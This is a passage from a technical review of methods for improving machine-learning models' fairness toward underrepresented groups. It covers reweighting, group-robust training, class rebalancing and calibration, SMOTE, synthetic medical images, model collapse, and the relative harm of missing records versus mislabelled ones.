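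Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, some set of fixed weights does as well as the changing ones. For other models, such weights may not exist. The paper shows this with a small example that has two data points and one adjustable number. A compromise setting keeps the loss on both points to 0.6 or less, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a setting with a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

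A model with a low training loss can still have a high error on new cases, especially in a small group. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant chosen by trial. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

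Like adaptive sampling, group-robust training helps little when a group's errors are mostly due to noise, and the extra weight it gives that group harms the other group.

### The cost in precision

A weight of nine does not turn one patient into nine. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise average:

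effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the invented data, 9,000 records have a weight of 1 and 1,000 have a weight of 9. The weights add up to 18,000 and their squares to 90,000, so the effective sample size is 18,000²/90,000, or 3,600. If losses vary equally in the two groups, an average that gives the groups equal weight is as precise as an unweighted average of 3,600 records, although the developer holds 10,000.

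The effective sample size after reweighting is still larger than the 2,000 records left after balancing by removal. But B has only 1,000 distinct people, and they account for 90% of the uncertainty in the average, so even unlimited records from A would raise the effective sample size only to 4,000. The limits on accuracy that Chatterji and colleagues proved also apply to reweighting, because it adds no new information about the minority.

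Rolf and colleagues prove a related result about estimating a weighted average of the groups' losses. The estimate is most precise when each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its loss, and the number of records collected from each group provides the rest of the adjustment. If losses vary equally in A and B, the best weights are therefore equal, and the developer should collect 5,000 records from each.

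### Why weights wear off in large networks

Reweighting works by changing which errors a model makes when it cannot fit every training example. A large network can often fit them all, which leaves no training errors to trade off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what weights do in that case. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other.

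The example weights had a strong effect early in training that faded as training continued. After 1,000 passes through the data, an average of 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label. The average was 78% among networks with identical example weights but different random starting points, so by then changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the starting point did.

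The effect of reweighting probably fades because of the form of the usual loss function. Once a network classifies an example correctly with a score of *m*, its loss is roughly e^(−*m*), so multiplying that loss by nine is the same as lowering the score by log 9, or about 2.2. This matters much less at a score of 40 than at a score of 4, and a network that fits all its data can keep raising its scores. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed this process formally to explain the fading that Byrd and Lipton observed.

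Anything that stops the scores from growing can preserve the effect of the weights. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large values of the parameters that training adjusts, restored part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not, although developers often treat the two as interchangeable. Byrd and Lipton find the remedy unsatisfying because the influence of a weight of nine then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. Developers have to choose that strength by checking worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

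Stopping early is the simpler option. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned a language model, BERT, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. Developers usually stop after three or four passes through the data, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights can therefore still matter in ordinary fine-tuning, even if their effect would eventually fade.

Group-robust training has the same problem, since a model with almost no training loss also has almost no loss on its worst training group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks until they fitted CelebA completely, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either standard or group-robust training. With early stopping, it was 25.0% for standard training and 88.3% for group-robust training. On MultiNLI, early stopping raised worst-group accuracy for group-robust training from 66.4% to 77.7%, while a stronger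 L2 penalty brought no improvement. Waterbirds was a partial exception, because group-robust training reached 76.9% even with a complete fit, compared with 60.0% for standard training.

Larger models can make the problem worse. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* trained networks of different widths on CelebA, with weights that gave each group equal influence. The narrowest network had a worst-group error rate of 25.6%. In networks wide enough to fit all the training images, the rate exceeded 60%, although their average error was lower.

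A simulation in the same paper helps explain this. In 300 of its 3,000 training examples, a misleading feature points the wrong way. The true signal is noisy, and under the simulation's settings even the best rule using that signal alone would misclassify about 16% of the examples, or 476. A network that must fit every example has to memorise the ones its rule gets wrong, so it has less to memorise if it relies on the misleading feature. Weighting the examples does not change how many it must memorise, because it memorises each one only once, whatever its weight. A smaller model cannot memorise the 300 exceptions, so the weights push it towards the true signal. Its worst-group error was 28.5%, compared with about 55% for the largest models. When all the groups were the same size, the larger models did better.

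Developers can also let the training process set each example's weight. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes several such methods, including one that keeps adjusting that weight while the network trains.

### How scarce a group must be

Rolf and colleagues also tested weighting on their five data sets, using different mixes of groups. Weighting helped most when one group supplied very little of the data. On photographs of animals and vehicles and on skin-lesion images, group-robust training reduced the groups' losses more than weights based on group size did. It sometimes also reduced the overall loss, for example when patients aged 55 and over supplied less than a fifth of the skin-lesion images.

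The gains from weighting shrank as the mix of groups approached the best one for the task. Weighting made little difference to the random forests that Rolf and colleagues trained on the census and online-course records, and it raised the loss of a logistic regression model on book ratings. The extra variance may explain the higher loss, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Rolf and colleagues conclude that weighting helps partly by compensating for a poor mix of training data, and that a good mix works better.

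Reweighting also becomes less reliable as a group's share of the data shrinks, which is where it offers the largest correction. If only 100 of the 10,000 invented records came from B, each would need a weight of 99 to balance the groups, and the effective sample size would fall to 396. A developer can limit this risk by capping the weights, but the groups would then be less equally balanced.

### Repeated label errors

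Giving a group more weight also gives its wrong labels more weight. Suppose 5% of B's 1,000 labels are wrong and all of A's are right. The 50 wrong labels make up 0.5% of the 10,000 examples. With a weight of nine, they count as 450 out of 18,000, or 2.5%, so they have five times as much influence on any rule the two groups share. Their share within B is still 5%. Random copying can also repeat one wrong record, say, fourteen times, and the model may then fit it as if it were a small pattern.

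There is little direct evidence on how much damage reweighting does by amplifying label errors. Byrd and Lipton reversed 5% of the labels in both classes of their cat and dog images, and weights still had little lasting effect as long as the network could fit the wrong labels too. This shows only that the effect of the weights still fades when some labels are wrong. Early stopping, which preserves the benefit of the weights, should also preserve the extra influence they give to any errors. Group-robust training may be more vulnerable than fixed weights, since wrong labels keep a group's loss high and the algorithm then raises that group's weight.

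Reweighing cannot correct individual labels either. If doctors missed half of B's cases, the weights in the table raise B's diagnosed share from 10% to 19%, close to the true 20%. But the 100 patients whose disease they missed are still labeled healthy, with a weight of 0.90 each, so the model learns that people with their symptoms are well.

### Distorted probabilities

A doctor may need to know a patient's actual risk, not just whether it is high. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that the disease occurs in about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk. Developers of clinical models often rebalance the outcome classes, the patients with and without the disease, because the disease is rare. The model then learns from data in which half the patients are ill.

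The size of the distortion depends on the disease rate. If 10% of patients are ill, balancing the classes multiplies the odds of illness by nine. A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, but the rebalanced model raises those odds to 9 to 19, a risk of 32%.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this with logistic regression on data from 3,369 women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 20% of which were malignant. Rebalancing, whether by removal or by repetition, left the model's ability to rank patients by risk unchanged. But it greatly inflated the probabilities. The calibration intercept, which is zero when predictions are right on average and negative when they are too high, was 0.06 without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The odds calculation predicts about −1.4. If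 doctors had treated every woman with a predicted risk of 30% or more, the rebalanced models would have done more harm than treating nobody, by a standard measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against necessary ones.

Rebalancing was meant to find more of the cancers. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the original model found only 31% of them, while the rebalanced models found between 69% and 75%. The researchers got the original model into the same range, without changing its predicted probabilities, by lowering its cut-off to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data.

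Later studies extended the result to other kinds of model. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 situations with six algorithms. Rebalancing generally led models to overestimate risk, though a random forest trained on repeated examples stayed well calibrated when 20% of patients had the outcome. Rebalancing also helped support vector machines and, to a lesser extent, random forests rank patients more accurately.

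Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used real data from 605,842 patients and included newer models such as TabPFN. Repeating the rarer class lowered the area under the curve, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, by 0.002. For one model of undiagnosed diabetes, the area was 0.83 with or without repetition, but the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities rose from 0.027 to 0.162. Predicting the average risk of 4% for everybody would give an error of about 0.04. Andersen and colleagues tested only adjustments that made the classes equal in size, and they note that a milder adjustment might do less damage.

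Developers can correct much of the distortion afterwards. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, re-estimating one constant corrected the average prediction in almost every case. Carriero and colleagues found that the same step reduced the overestimates of risk but did not correct predictions that were too close to 0% or 100%. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a formula that converts a rebalanced model's probabilities back to the original scale. Models that used it generally performed better in simulations and on data from a stroke trial.

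These studies rebalanced outcomes, but weighting groups of people has a different effect. Giving all of B's patients a weight of nine leaves the disease rate within B unchanged. The model's probabilities need not shift if it can tell the groups apart, but otherwise it has to compromise between their rates. Suppose A has nine times as many patients as B, the true rates are 20% in A and 10% in B, and nothing in the records helps to predict who is ill. Standard training would predict a 19% risk for everyone, and training with equal group weights would predict 15%. Equal weighting would therefore reduce B's overestimate from 9 points to 5 but increase A's underestimate from 1 point to 5.

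Reweighing, by contrast, is meant to change the rate within each group. A model that can identify B's patients would learn an average risk of 19% for them, although their records show 10%. If the records are accurate, this nearly doubles B's estimated risk and could lead to unnecessary treatment. But if doctors overlooked half of B's cases, 19% is close to the true rate, and recalibrating the model to the recorded diagnoses would reintroduce the bias.

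## The case for synthetic examples and the risks they carry

Reweighting makes each of the 1,000 people from group B count for more but adds no new people. Synthetic data are meant to add variety as well as weight. A developer could generate 8,000 labeled artificial records for B and train on 18,000 records split equally between the groups, without the expense of recruiting patients or the wait for their outcomes. Whether the artificial records help depends largely on what their generator, the program that makes them, could learn about B and from which data.

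### Interpolating between neighbours

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, introduced the best-known generator for tables of numbers, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. It picks a real example *x* from the minority class, chooses at random one of its five nearest neighbours in the same class, *y*, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

new example = *x* + *λ*(*y* − *x*),

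where *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose two measurements describe each patient, and *x* is (6, 4) and *y* is (4, 3). The difference is (−2, −1), so *λ* = 0.25 gives a new patient at (5.5, 3.75) and *λ* = 0.5 gives one at (5, 3.5). Both get the minority label.

SMOTE corrects a weakness of copying patients' records by adding new points between patients instead. A decision tree splits the data at thresholds, so if one spot holds nine copies of a patient, the tree can draw a tiny box around that spot. Points between patients lead it to draw larger boxes, which are more likely to contain patients from outside the training data. On a mammography data set with 260 calcifications among 11,183 cases, trees trained with SMOTE were smaller than trees trained on many copies and found more of the calcifications.

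SMOTE deals with rare classes, such as patients with a disease. To use it for groups of people, developers can apply it separately to each combination of group and label, so that new diagnosed patients in group B lie between real ones. There is little evidence on how this affects groups. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) searched the medical literature for studies that compared group disparities with and without oversampling of any kind, and found five. Four reported smaller disparities with oversampling, and one reported mixed effects.

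The evidence on classes is much larger and less favorable. In tests by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE produced a higher G-mean than training on the unaltered data in 83.5% of comparisons. The G-mean combines a model's accuracy on the two classes at a fixed cut-off. SMOTE produced a higher area under the curve, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, in only 49.7%. With strong models, adjusting the cut-off raised the G-mean more than SMOTE did. SMOTE also made TabPFN-3.5, a recent version of the pre-trained model for tables, slightly worse at ranking cases. Much of SMOTE's benefit therefore seems to come from shifting the cut-off, which developers can do without inventing any records.

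Interpolation also cannot move the boundary of a maximum-margin linear model. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, the leftmost of the 1,000 minority examples lay at +0.91 and the boundary at +0.30, too far into the minority's side. Every point that SMOTE adds lies between two existing minority examples, so the leftmost one stays at +0.91 and the boundary does not move. The same holds with many features, because the new points stay inside the region that the real minority examples enclose.

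New points also vary less than real ones. If *x* and *y* were a random pair from a class with variance σ², the new points would have a variance of σ² times the average of (1 − *λ*)² + *λ*², which is two-thirds of σ². Close neighbours resemble each other, so the loss of variance is usually smaller, but in data with many features even the nearest neighbours can be far apart. Intharah and colleagues cite a study showing that on such data SMOTE preserves a class's averages but reduces its variability.

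### Generators that take a group and a label

Interpolation does not suit images, since a blend of two chest X-rays looks like a double exposure. Developers often use diffusion models instead, which learn to remove noise from images in small steps and can then turn pure noise into a new image. If the training images are labeled with each patient's diagnosis and group, the developer can request a particular combination, such as a woman with fluid in the lungs. Language models can similarly write synthetic text records.

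Such a generator can transfer variation from one group to another. Group A's 9,000 images may cover many scanners, postures and disease stages that group B's 1,000 images lack, and the generator can combine these with the features it has learned from B. If the generator was first trained on a large outside collection, it may also have learned features of people like those in B that are missing from the developer's own data.

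A generator can't add information about group B that its sources lack. Suppose a disease causes a rash in 30% of group B's patients, but the data include only 20 of them, 9 of whom have the rash. A generator that accurately reproduces these data will give the rash to about 45% of 8,000 artificial patients. The estimate from the 20 real patients has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Counting the artificial patients as real when training a model would make that estimate seem accurate to within about one point.

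Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that the main test for using synthetic data is whether it adds information about the people the model will serve. When a generator trains only on the developer's own records, they argue, its output may smooth the model's decision boundary but adds no such information. A generator that draws on another hospital's patients, a large pre-trained model or expert knowledge can add some if the source is relevant to those people.

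*Beyond Privacy* (2023) is more optimistic, arguing that developers can generate fair data from unfair real data by constraining the generator. This is compatible with the argument by Kulynych and colleagues, because the constraint adds knowledge from outside the data. A developer who believes that sex should not affect a loan decision can remove that link from the synthetic records, but no such constraint would show how a disease looks in patients nobody has examined.

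The number of synthetic records also matters. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) points out that adding records for one combination of group and label increases its weight in training, just as reweighting does. An exactly balanced dataset may not be the one that best narrows the equal opportunity gap.

### Evidence from medical images

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best evidence for synthetic data in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained diffusion models on medical images, used them to generate new images, and trained classifiers on the real and synthetic images together. When they conditioned the generator on group, they generated images of each group equally often but kept the original mix of diagnoses, which avoids the distorted probabilities that rebalancing outcomes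 can cause.

The chest X-ray experiment used 201,055 images from one collection for training, and images from that collection and a second one for testing. On the second collection, synthetic images raised the average area under the curve for five conditions by 5.2% and narrowed the gap between men and women by 44.6%, both relative to the baseline. On the first, they narrowed the gap between racial groups by 31.7%.

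One experiment on skin conditions used at most 100 labelled training cases from the underrepresented sex. Oversampling these cases narrowed the gap between the sexes slightly, and synthetic images conditioned on diagnosis and sex narrowed it much more. With the synthetic images, the share of high-risk skin cancers that the model detected rose in relative terms by 27.3% on patients like those in the training data and by 63.5% on Australian patients. Among the Australians, the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. The sex that was scarce in training was more common in the Australian data, which may have enlarged the overall gain.

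The skin-image generator was also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian collection, whereas the classifier had no Australian training images. Kulynych and colleagues attribute the method's success to such outside information. That explanation fits the X-ray results less well, because the X-ray generator had no images from the second collection, though it was trained on X-rays with uncertain diagnoses, which the classifier could not use. Ktena and colleagues also suggest that synthetic images work as a form of regularization.

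Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tested whether it matters at what stage a model is trained on artificial images. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to produce chest CT slices with or without signs of COVID-19, then generated 40,000 slices, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis. The table gives the average Matthews correlation across ten groups defined by sex and age, and the correlation for the worst-scoring group. On this measure of accuracy, 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

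| Training data | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic slices together | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Training on artificial slices first and real ones afterwards gave by far the best result for the worst group. Balance seems to have contributed, since artificial slices in the same proportions as the real data, used the same way, scored about 0.12 lower. But when only 500 real slices were available, mixing in the 40,000 artificial ones made the classifier worse.

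The generator had trained on 62,829 other real slices, from 644 patients, so the last row does not mean that 585 real slices are enough. Based on the paper's description of its data split, the researchers also seem to have tested the classifiers on the generator's training slices. If so, the artificial images carried information about the test patients into the classifiers' training, and the results would probably be weaker on new patients.

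Other recent gains are smaller. In a chest X-ray experiment, *FairGen* (2026) raised the area under the curve for men from 0.71 to 0.74. The original figure for women was 0.76, so the gap narrowed mainly because the model improved for men, the group on which it had performed worse. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) used synthetic X-rays for pretraining and reduced the gap between groups from 0.051 to 0.038 on one collection, but the confidence intervals for those figures overlap widely. On another collection the gap hardly changed, although overall performance improved by 3.3%.

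### Artificial against real examples

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how useful an artificial example is compared with another real one. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) tested this with pictures of early embryos, replacing real training images one for one with artificial images of the same grade. Accuracy fell by varying amounts, and the loss was statistically significant in every model once more than 60% of the images were artificial. Below that level, some losses could have been due to chance, but this doesn't show that artificial images are as good as real ones.

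In face recognition, *AugGen* (2025) started with 160,000 real images and found that adding about 600,000 artificial ones improved accuracy as much as adding 110,000 real ones. On average, an artificial image therefore helped less than a fifth as much as a real one, though artificial images may still have been the better choice if they cost little enough.

Artificial records may help more when real data are scarce. *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples* (2025) reports that they raised the area under the curve by an average of 15.6% on seven small data sets, much more than repeating existing records did. But that average uses the generator and the number of artificial records that worked best for each data set, so it overstates the method's benefit. Kulynych and colleagues cite other studies in which generators trained only on the original data did about as well as oversampling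 or SMOTE, or modestly better.

None of these comparisons measured error rates for each group. The group that most needs help usually has the fewest real examples for a generator to learn from, so a synthetic record for group B may help less than the average results suggest.

### Near copies of a few people

An outsider can recover real records from SMOTE's output. Each artificial record lies on a line between two real ones, so a real record appears where several lines meet. *SMOTE and Mirrors* (2025) used this geometry to reconstruct real minority records from purely artificial data. The attack made no false identifications and, as Intharah and colleagues report, recovered 85% of the real records on average. It recovered nearly all of them when the majority was at least 20 times as large as the minority.

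This is a privacy problem, but it also shows how little new information the records contain. Suppose B has 20 real photographs, and a ruler appears beside the skin in three of them. A generator that stays close to its sources would put a ruler in about 1,200 of 8,000 artificial photographs, which gives the model many more chances to treat the ruler as a sign of disease. Diffusion models depend less on particular pairs of examples, but they can also memorise training data. Ktena and colleagues list the memorisation of rare groups and conditions among the unsolved problems.

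### Stereotypes and wrong anatomy

A generator with few examples of a group fills the gaps with what it learned from other data. It may give women with a disease the symptoms usual in men, or draw every older patient from the same narrow type. Kulynych and colleagues repeat a warning that synthetic data may contain caricatures of minority groups. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) warn of a related danger, "diversity-washing", in which artificial faces make a data set look more representative than it is.

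A generator can produce poor images of some groups even when its training data contains equal numbers of each. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a generator on FairFace, a collection of faces they chose because it is balanced by race and sex. The generator still failed to produce adequate images of people of any race other than white.

*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) measured the mismatch in medical images indirectly, by running a classifier on artificial patients from three generators. The share of disease that the classifier missed differed from its share on real patients by 9.7 percentage points for the best generator and 28.4 for the worst. Some signs of disease must therefore have been easier or harder to detect in the artificial patients than in real ones. We cannot tell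 from these figures which signs were wrong, but radiologists could test this directly by comparing real and artificial anatomy for each group. In the study by Ktena and colleagues, dermatologists diagnosed artificial skin images about as accurately as real ones. This suggests that the images reproduced the main signs of each condition, but it is weaker evidence that they reproduced how those signs vary between groups.

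### Wrong labels on artificial examples

Developers label each synthetic image with the group and diagnosis they asked the generator to produce, but the image may not match that label. Ibrahim and colleagues trained separate models to recognise sex and age from CT slices and applied them to synthetic slices. The recognised sex matched the request in 84% to 85% of images, but the age group matched in only 33% to 37%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five groups. A model that detected COVID-19 distinguished almost perfectly between slices requested with and without the disease.

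Age may be hard to read from a single slice, so some of the mismatches could be errors by the age model. The result still casts doubt on the explanation for the improved worst-group score. If many of the slices requested for patients over 80 resemble those of younger people, they add less information about the over-80s than the same number of accurate slices would, and part of the gain may have come from pretraining in general.

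SMOTE can attach the wrong label for a different reason. In the two-point example, it labels a new patient at (5, 3.5) as ill because both neighbours are ill, even if every real patient near that point is healthy. The risk is greater for small groups, because their nearest neighbours are further apart and the lines between them cross more space with no examples from the group. Intharah and colleagues cite work, all from one research group, in which SMOTE's artificial points often lay closer to majority examples the researchers had held back than to minority ones. Only 6 of the 71 studies they reviewed examined the resampled data directly instead of judging it by a classifier's score.

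Generators also reproduce errors in the original labels, so they can amplify label bias just as reweighting does.

### Rare cases and differential privacy

Organisations that want to share synthetic records often add differential privacy, a guarantee that no one person's record can change the generator's output by more than a set amount. Generators usually do this by adding random noise to what they learn from the data. The guarantee conflicts with representing small groups accurately, because traits that only a few people share could also identify them.

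Suppose a generator works from counts and the noise typically changes each count by 10. If the data contain 1,800 diagnosed patients in A and 100 in B, the noise changes A's count by about 0.6% and B's by 10%. A complication that affects five people in B could disappear or seem three times as common as it is.

Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, compared several private generators of synthetic data. PrivBayes made the groups more equal in size, while PATE-GAN made them less equal. Whether the group sizes became more or less equal, classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost more accuracy on minority subgroups, or lost it less predictably. A developer who checked only whether the synthetic data preserved B's share could miss this loss of accuracy.

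Privacy noise is only part of the reason synthetic data reproduces some groups less accurately than others. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested generators on artificial populations whose true patterns the researchers knew. Generators reproduced a group less accurately when it had fewer records or when its features depended on each other in more complex ways, and the two effects added up. One generator that used no privacy noise reproduced the groups equally well in the basic setting and when one group was more complex, but not when that group was also small. PrivBayes slightly but consistently disadvantaged the minority even with a very weak privacy guarantee, which requires little noise.

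*A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact* (2023) proposes a method for reducing the unequal effect of differential privacy and tests it with three generators. Better algorithms may spread the losses more evenly, but they cannot both preserve every detail of a very small group and hide each of its members.

### Training on earlier models' output

Developers may train later generators on synthetic records, either deliberately or because they collect them from the internet along with real ones. Over several rounds, this can cause model collapse, in which the data lose their rare cases and drift towards a few common types.

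Synthetic data lose rare cases from small groups first. Suppose a finding occurs in 0.2% of both groups, or 2 of B's 1,000 records and 18 of A's 9,000. If a perfect generator draws new data sets of the same size at random, the chance that B's new records don't include the finding is 0.998^1,000, or about 13.5%. For A, the chance is less than one in 60 million. If the finding is missing from B's new records, a later generator trained only on those records cannot restore it.

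Wyllie and colleagues measured such losses in chains of models, training each generator on its predecessor's images and each classifier on labels from the classifier before it. On CelebA, where the classifier predicted whether people had rated a face attractive, the minority sex eventually disappeared from the generated images, and accuracy fell by 15%. The outcome was hard to predict from the starting data. On FairFace, image quality deteriorated but the groups' proportions were maintained.

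In medicine, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that rare but important findings, such as a collapsed lung, disappeared from generated content, and the patients in it became disproportionately middle-aged men. Physicians who did not know which documents were generated judged those documents clinically useless after two rounds, although the models remained confident throughout.

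The bias can grow before a model shows other problems. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions, then retrained it five times on biographies it had written. To measure bias, they averaged the squared gaps between men and women in how often the model recognised the correct profession. When each artificial biography began with 30 tokens (words or parts of words) from a real one, this score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round and to 19.4 by the fifth. Performance on a general knowledge test hardly changed in the first round but fell considerably later.

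Perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, improved in every round. This is weak evidence of quality because the researchers measured it on the data used in that round, and a model can easily predict text like its own. In a second version, the model saw three complete biographies as examples and wrote new ones from scratch. The bias score rose to 18.8 in the second round but returned to 13.5 by the fifth, as accuracy on professions fell from 80% to 72%. The bias score may have fallen because the model was getting worse for everyone.

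Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found in *Data Feedback Loops* that how much feedback amplifies bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Suppose 60% of the nurses in a data set are women. If a model also makes 60% of its invented nurses women, the bias doesn't grow, apart from chance variation. A model that always chooses the likelier sex makes all of them women, and the next model learns from those examples.

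### Mixing, filtering and testing on real people

Keeping real data in every round of training is the best-supported protection against collapse. When Wyllie and colleagues trained on equal parts real and artificial data, the decline was much slower. Real data also help in a single round. For locating people's joints in photographs, *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026) reports a score of 0.746 with real images, 0.449 with artificial ones and 0.761 with both. The small gain from mixing could be due to chance, since it comes from a single training run, but the gap between real and artificial images is far too large for that.

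Wyllie and colleagues also tried to balance the groups in each training batch. They generated 25% to 33% more candidates than they needed, depending on the data set, chose equal numbers from each combination of group and label where they could, and filled any remaining places at random. This reduced unfairness on CelebA and on two sets of coloured digits, but not on FairFace, where the first generator had produced too few usable images of most races for selection to correct the problem.

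Filtering removes artificial examples that look unrealistic. *MedEqualizer* (2025) generates patient records for every subgroup with fewer than 150 real ones and keeps only those that pass two tests. One test fits a boundary around most of the real data and rejects new records that fall outside it. This can catch impossible patients, but it may also reject realistic records of unusual patients, who are often the reason for generating data. In the joint-location experiment, filtering did not help, and the score with artificial images alone fell from 0.449 to 0.430.

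Whatever the training data contain, developers need data from real people to test whether the model has improved. Kulynych and colleagues note that this is often feasible, because a few hundred cases may be enough for testing when training would take thousands. When Wyllie and colleagues instead tested each classifier against labels from its predecessor, it seemed almost 100% accurate and fair to both groups, even as its accuracy on real data fell.

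Developers must also keep the real test cases separate from the generator. If a developer applies SMOTE before dividing the data, some synthetic training records will be interpolated partly from test patients' data, and the model will seem more accurate than it is. Intharah and colleagues reviewed 110 applications of resampling and found this mistake in 46.

Very small groups may not have enough real patients even to test a model, so some researchers propose testing on artificial patients too. In the CompDiff experiments, real test data gave the most accurate results for the nine most common combinations of sex, race and age, but artificial patients were useful for rarer ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found that tests on artificial patients ranked groups by performance in the same order as tests on a large set of real patients, though part of that set had also been used to train the generator.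 The danger is that a generator that misrepresents B in the training data will misrepresent B in the same way in the test data, so the model will pass. It is safer to use artificial patients to decide which groups to recruit real test patients from first.

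## Whether a group's share of the data or the quality of its labels matters more

Collecting, reweighting and generating records all increase group B's influence on the model, but none corrects B's labels. A developer with a limited budget therefore has to choose between paying for more records and paying someone to check the existing labels.

Ceccon and colleagues used seven data sets to compare the effects of missing records and wrong labels. In each, they damaged the training data for a historically disadvantaged group. In some runs they removed 20%, 80% or all of the group's records. In others they kept every record but changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative. A positive label meant either a favourable outcome, such as a high income, or a disease that needed treatment. They left the test data unaltered and repeated each run ten times.

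The table gives the equal opportunity gap in percentage points, for logistic regression on tabular data and neural networks on images. Proxy strength measures how well a second model can predict the group from the other features, on a scale from 0.5 (random guessing) to 1. The Crime dataset describes American communities, Folktables is a census survey used to predict employment, and Fitzpatrick17k contains photographs of skin conditions.

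| Data set and group | Proxy strength | Unaltered | Group removed | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime, non-white | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables, non-white | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
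| German credit, aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the whole group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount only for women in Adult and in the NIH X-rays. In every row, mislabelling one in five of the group's positives left a gap at least as large as removing the group did.

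A group's share can seem unimportant in Adult because only the first few thousand records of women affected the gap much. After the researchers removed 80% of the women, the gap was still only 9 points. Adult has more than 45,000 records, so over 2,000 women remained in the training data, which is plenty for logistic regression. Removing them too raised the gap to 21 points, or to 30 with a random forest.

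Some of the other results are too imprecise to show that share is unimportant. The German credit data cover 1,000 applicants, so a test set of 100 has about 19 young people, about 11 of them good credit risks. The gap on the unaltered data had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs, which could hide a sizeable effect.

### How wrong labels shift a group's risk

A short calculation shows why mislabelling does more harm than random removal. Suppose a model estimates risk accurately from the labels it receives, and can tell who belongs to group B. If a share *f* of B's positive labels are changed to negative at random, the model's estimate for a member of B becomes

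estimated risk = (1 − *f*) × true risk.

With *f* = 0.2, a patient needs a true risk of 62.5% to reach a cut-off of 50%. Once *f* passes 0.5, even a patient who is certainly ill does not reach it. Removing B's records at random takes out positives and negatives in the same proportion, so the estimates become less precise but do not shift in one direction.

The harm is much smaller if the model cannot identify who belongs to B. Suppose 1,800 people in A and 200 in B all have a disease with the same unmistakable signs, but doctors overlooked 120 of the cases in B. A model that can identify B's members estimates their risk at 40%, so with a cut-off of 50% it misses every case in B. A model that cannot distinguish the groups is trained on 1,880 diagnoses among 2,000 people, so it estimates a 94% risk for everyone with the signs and detects every case in both groups.

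The experiments by Ceccon and colleagues follow this pattern. In the NIH X-rays, proxies for sex are almost perfect. When all the women's positive labels were wrong, the share of women's disease that the model found fell from 44% to 3%, while the share for men did not fall. In Folktables, where proxies for race are weak, the model still found 66% of employed non-white people, down from 79%. The figure for white people also fell, from 83% to 75%, because the model applied the wrong labels to everybody. Mislabelling widened the gap less when the researchers removed the features most correlated with the group, one at a time. Removing them had a larger effect in Adult, which had stronger proxies.

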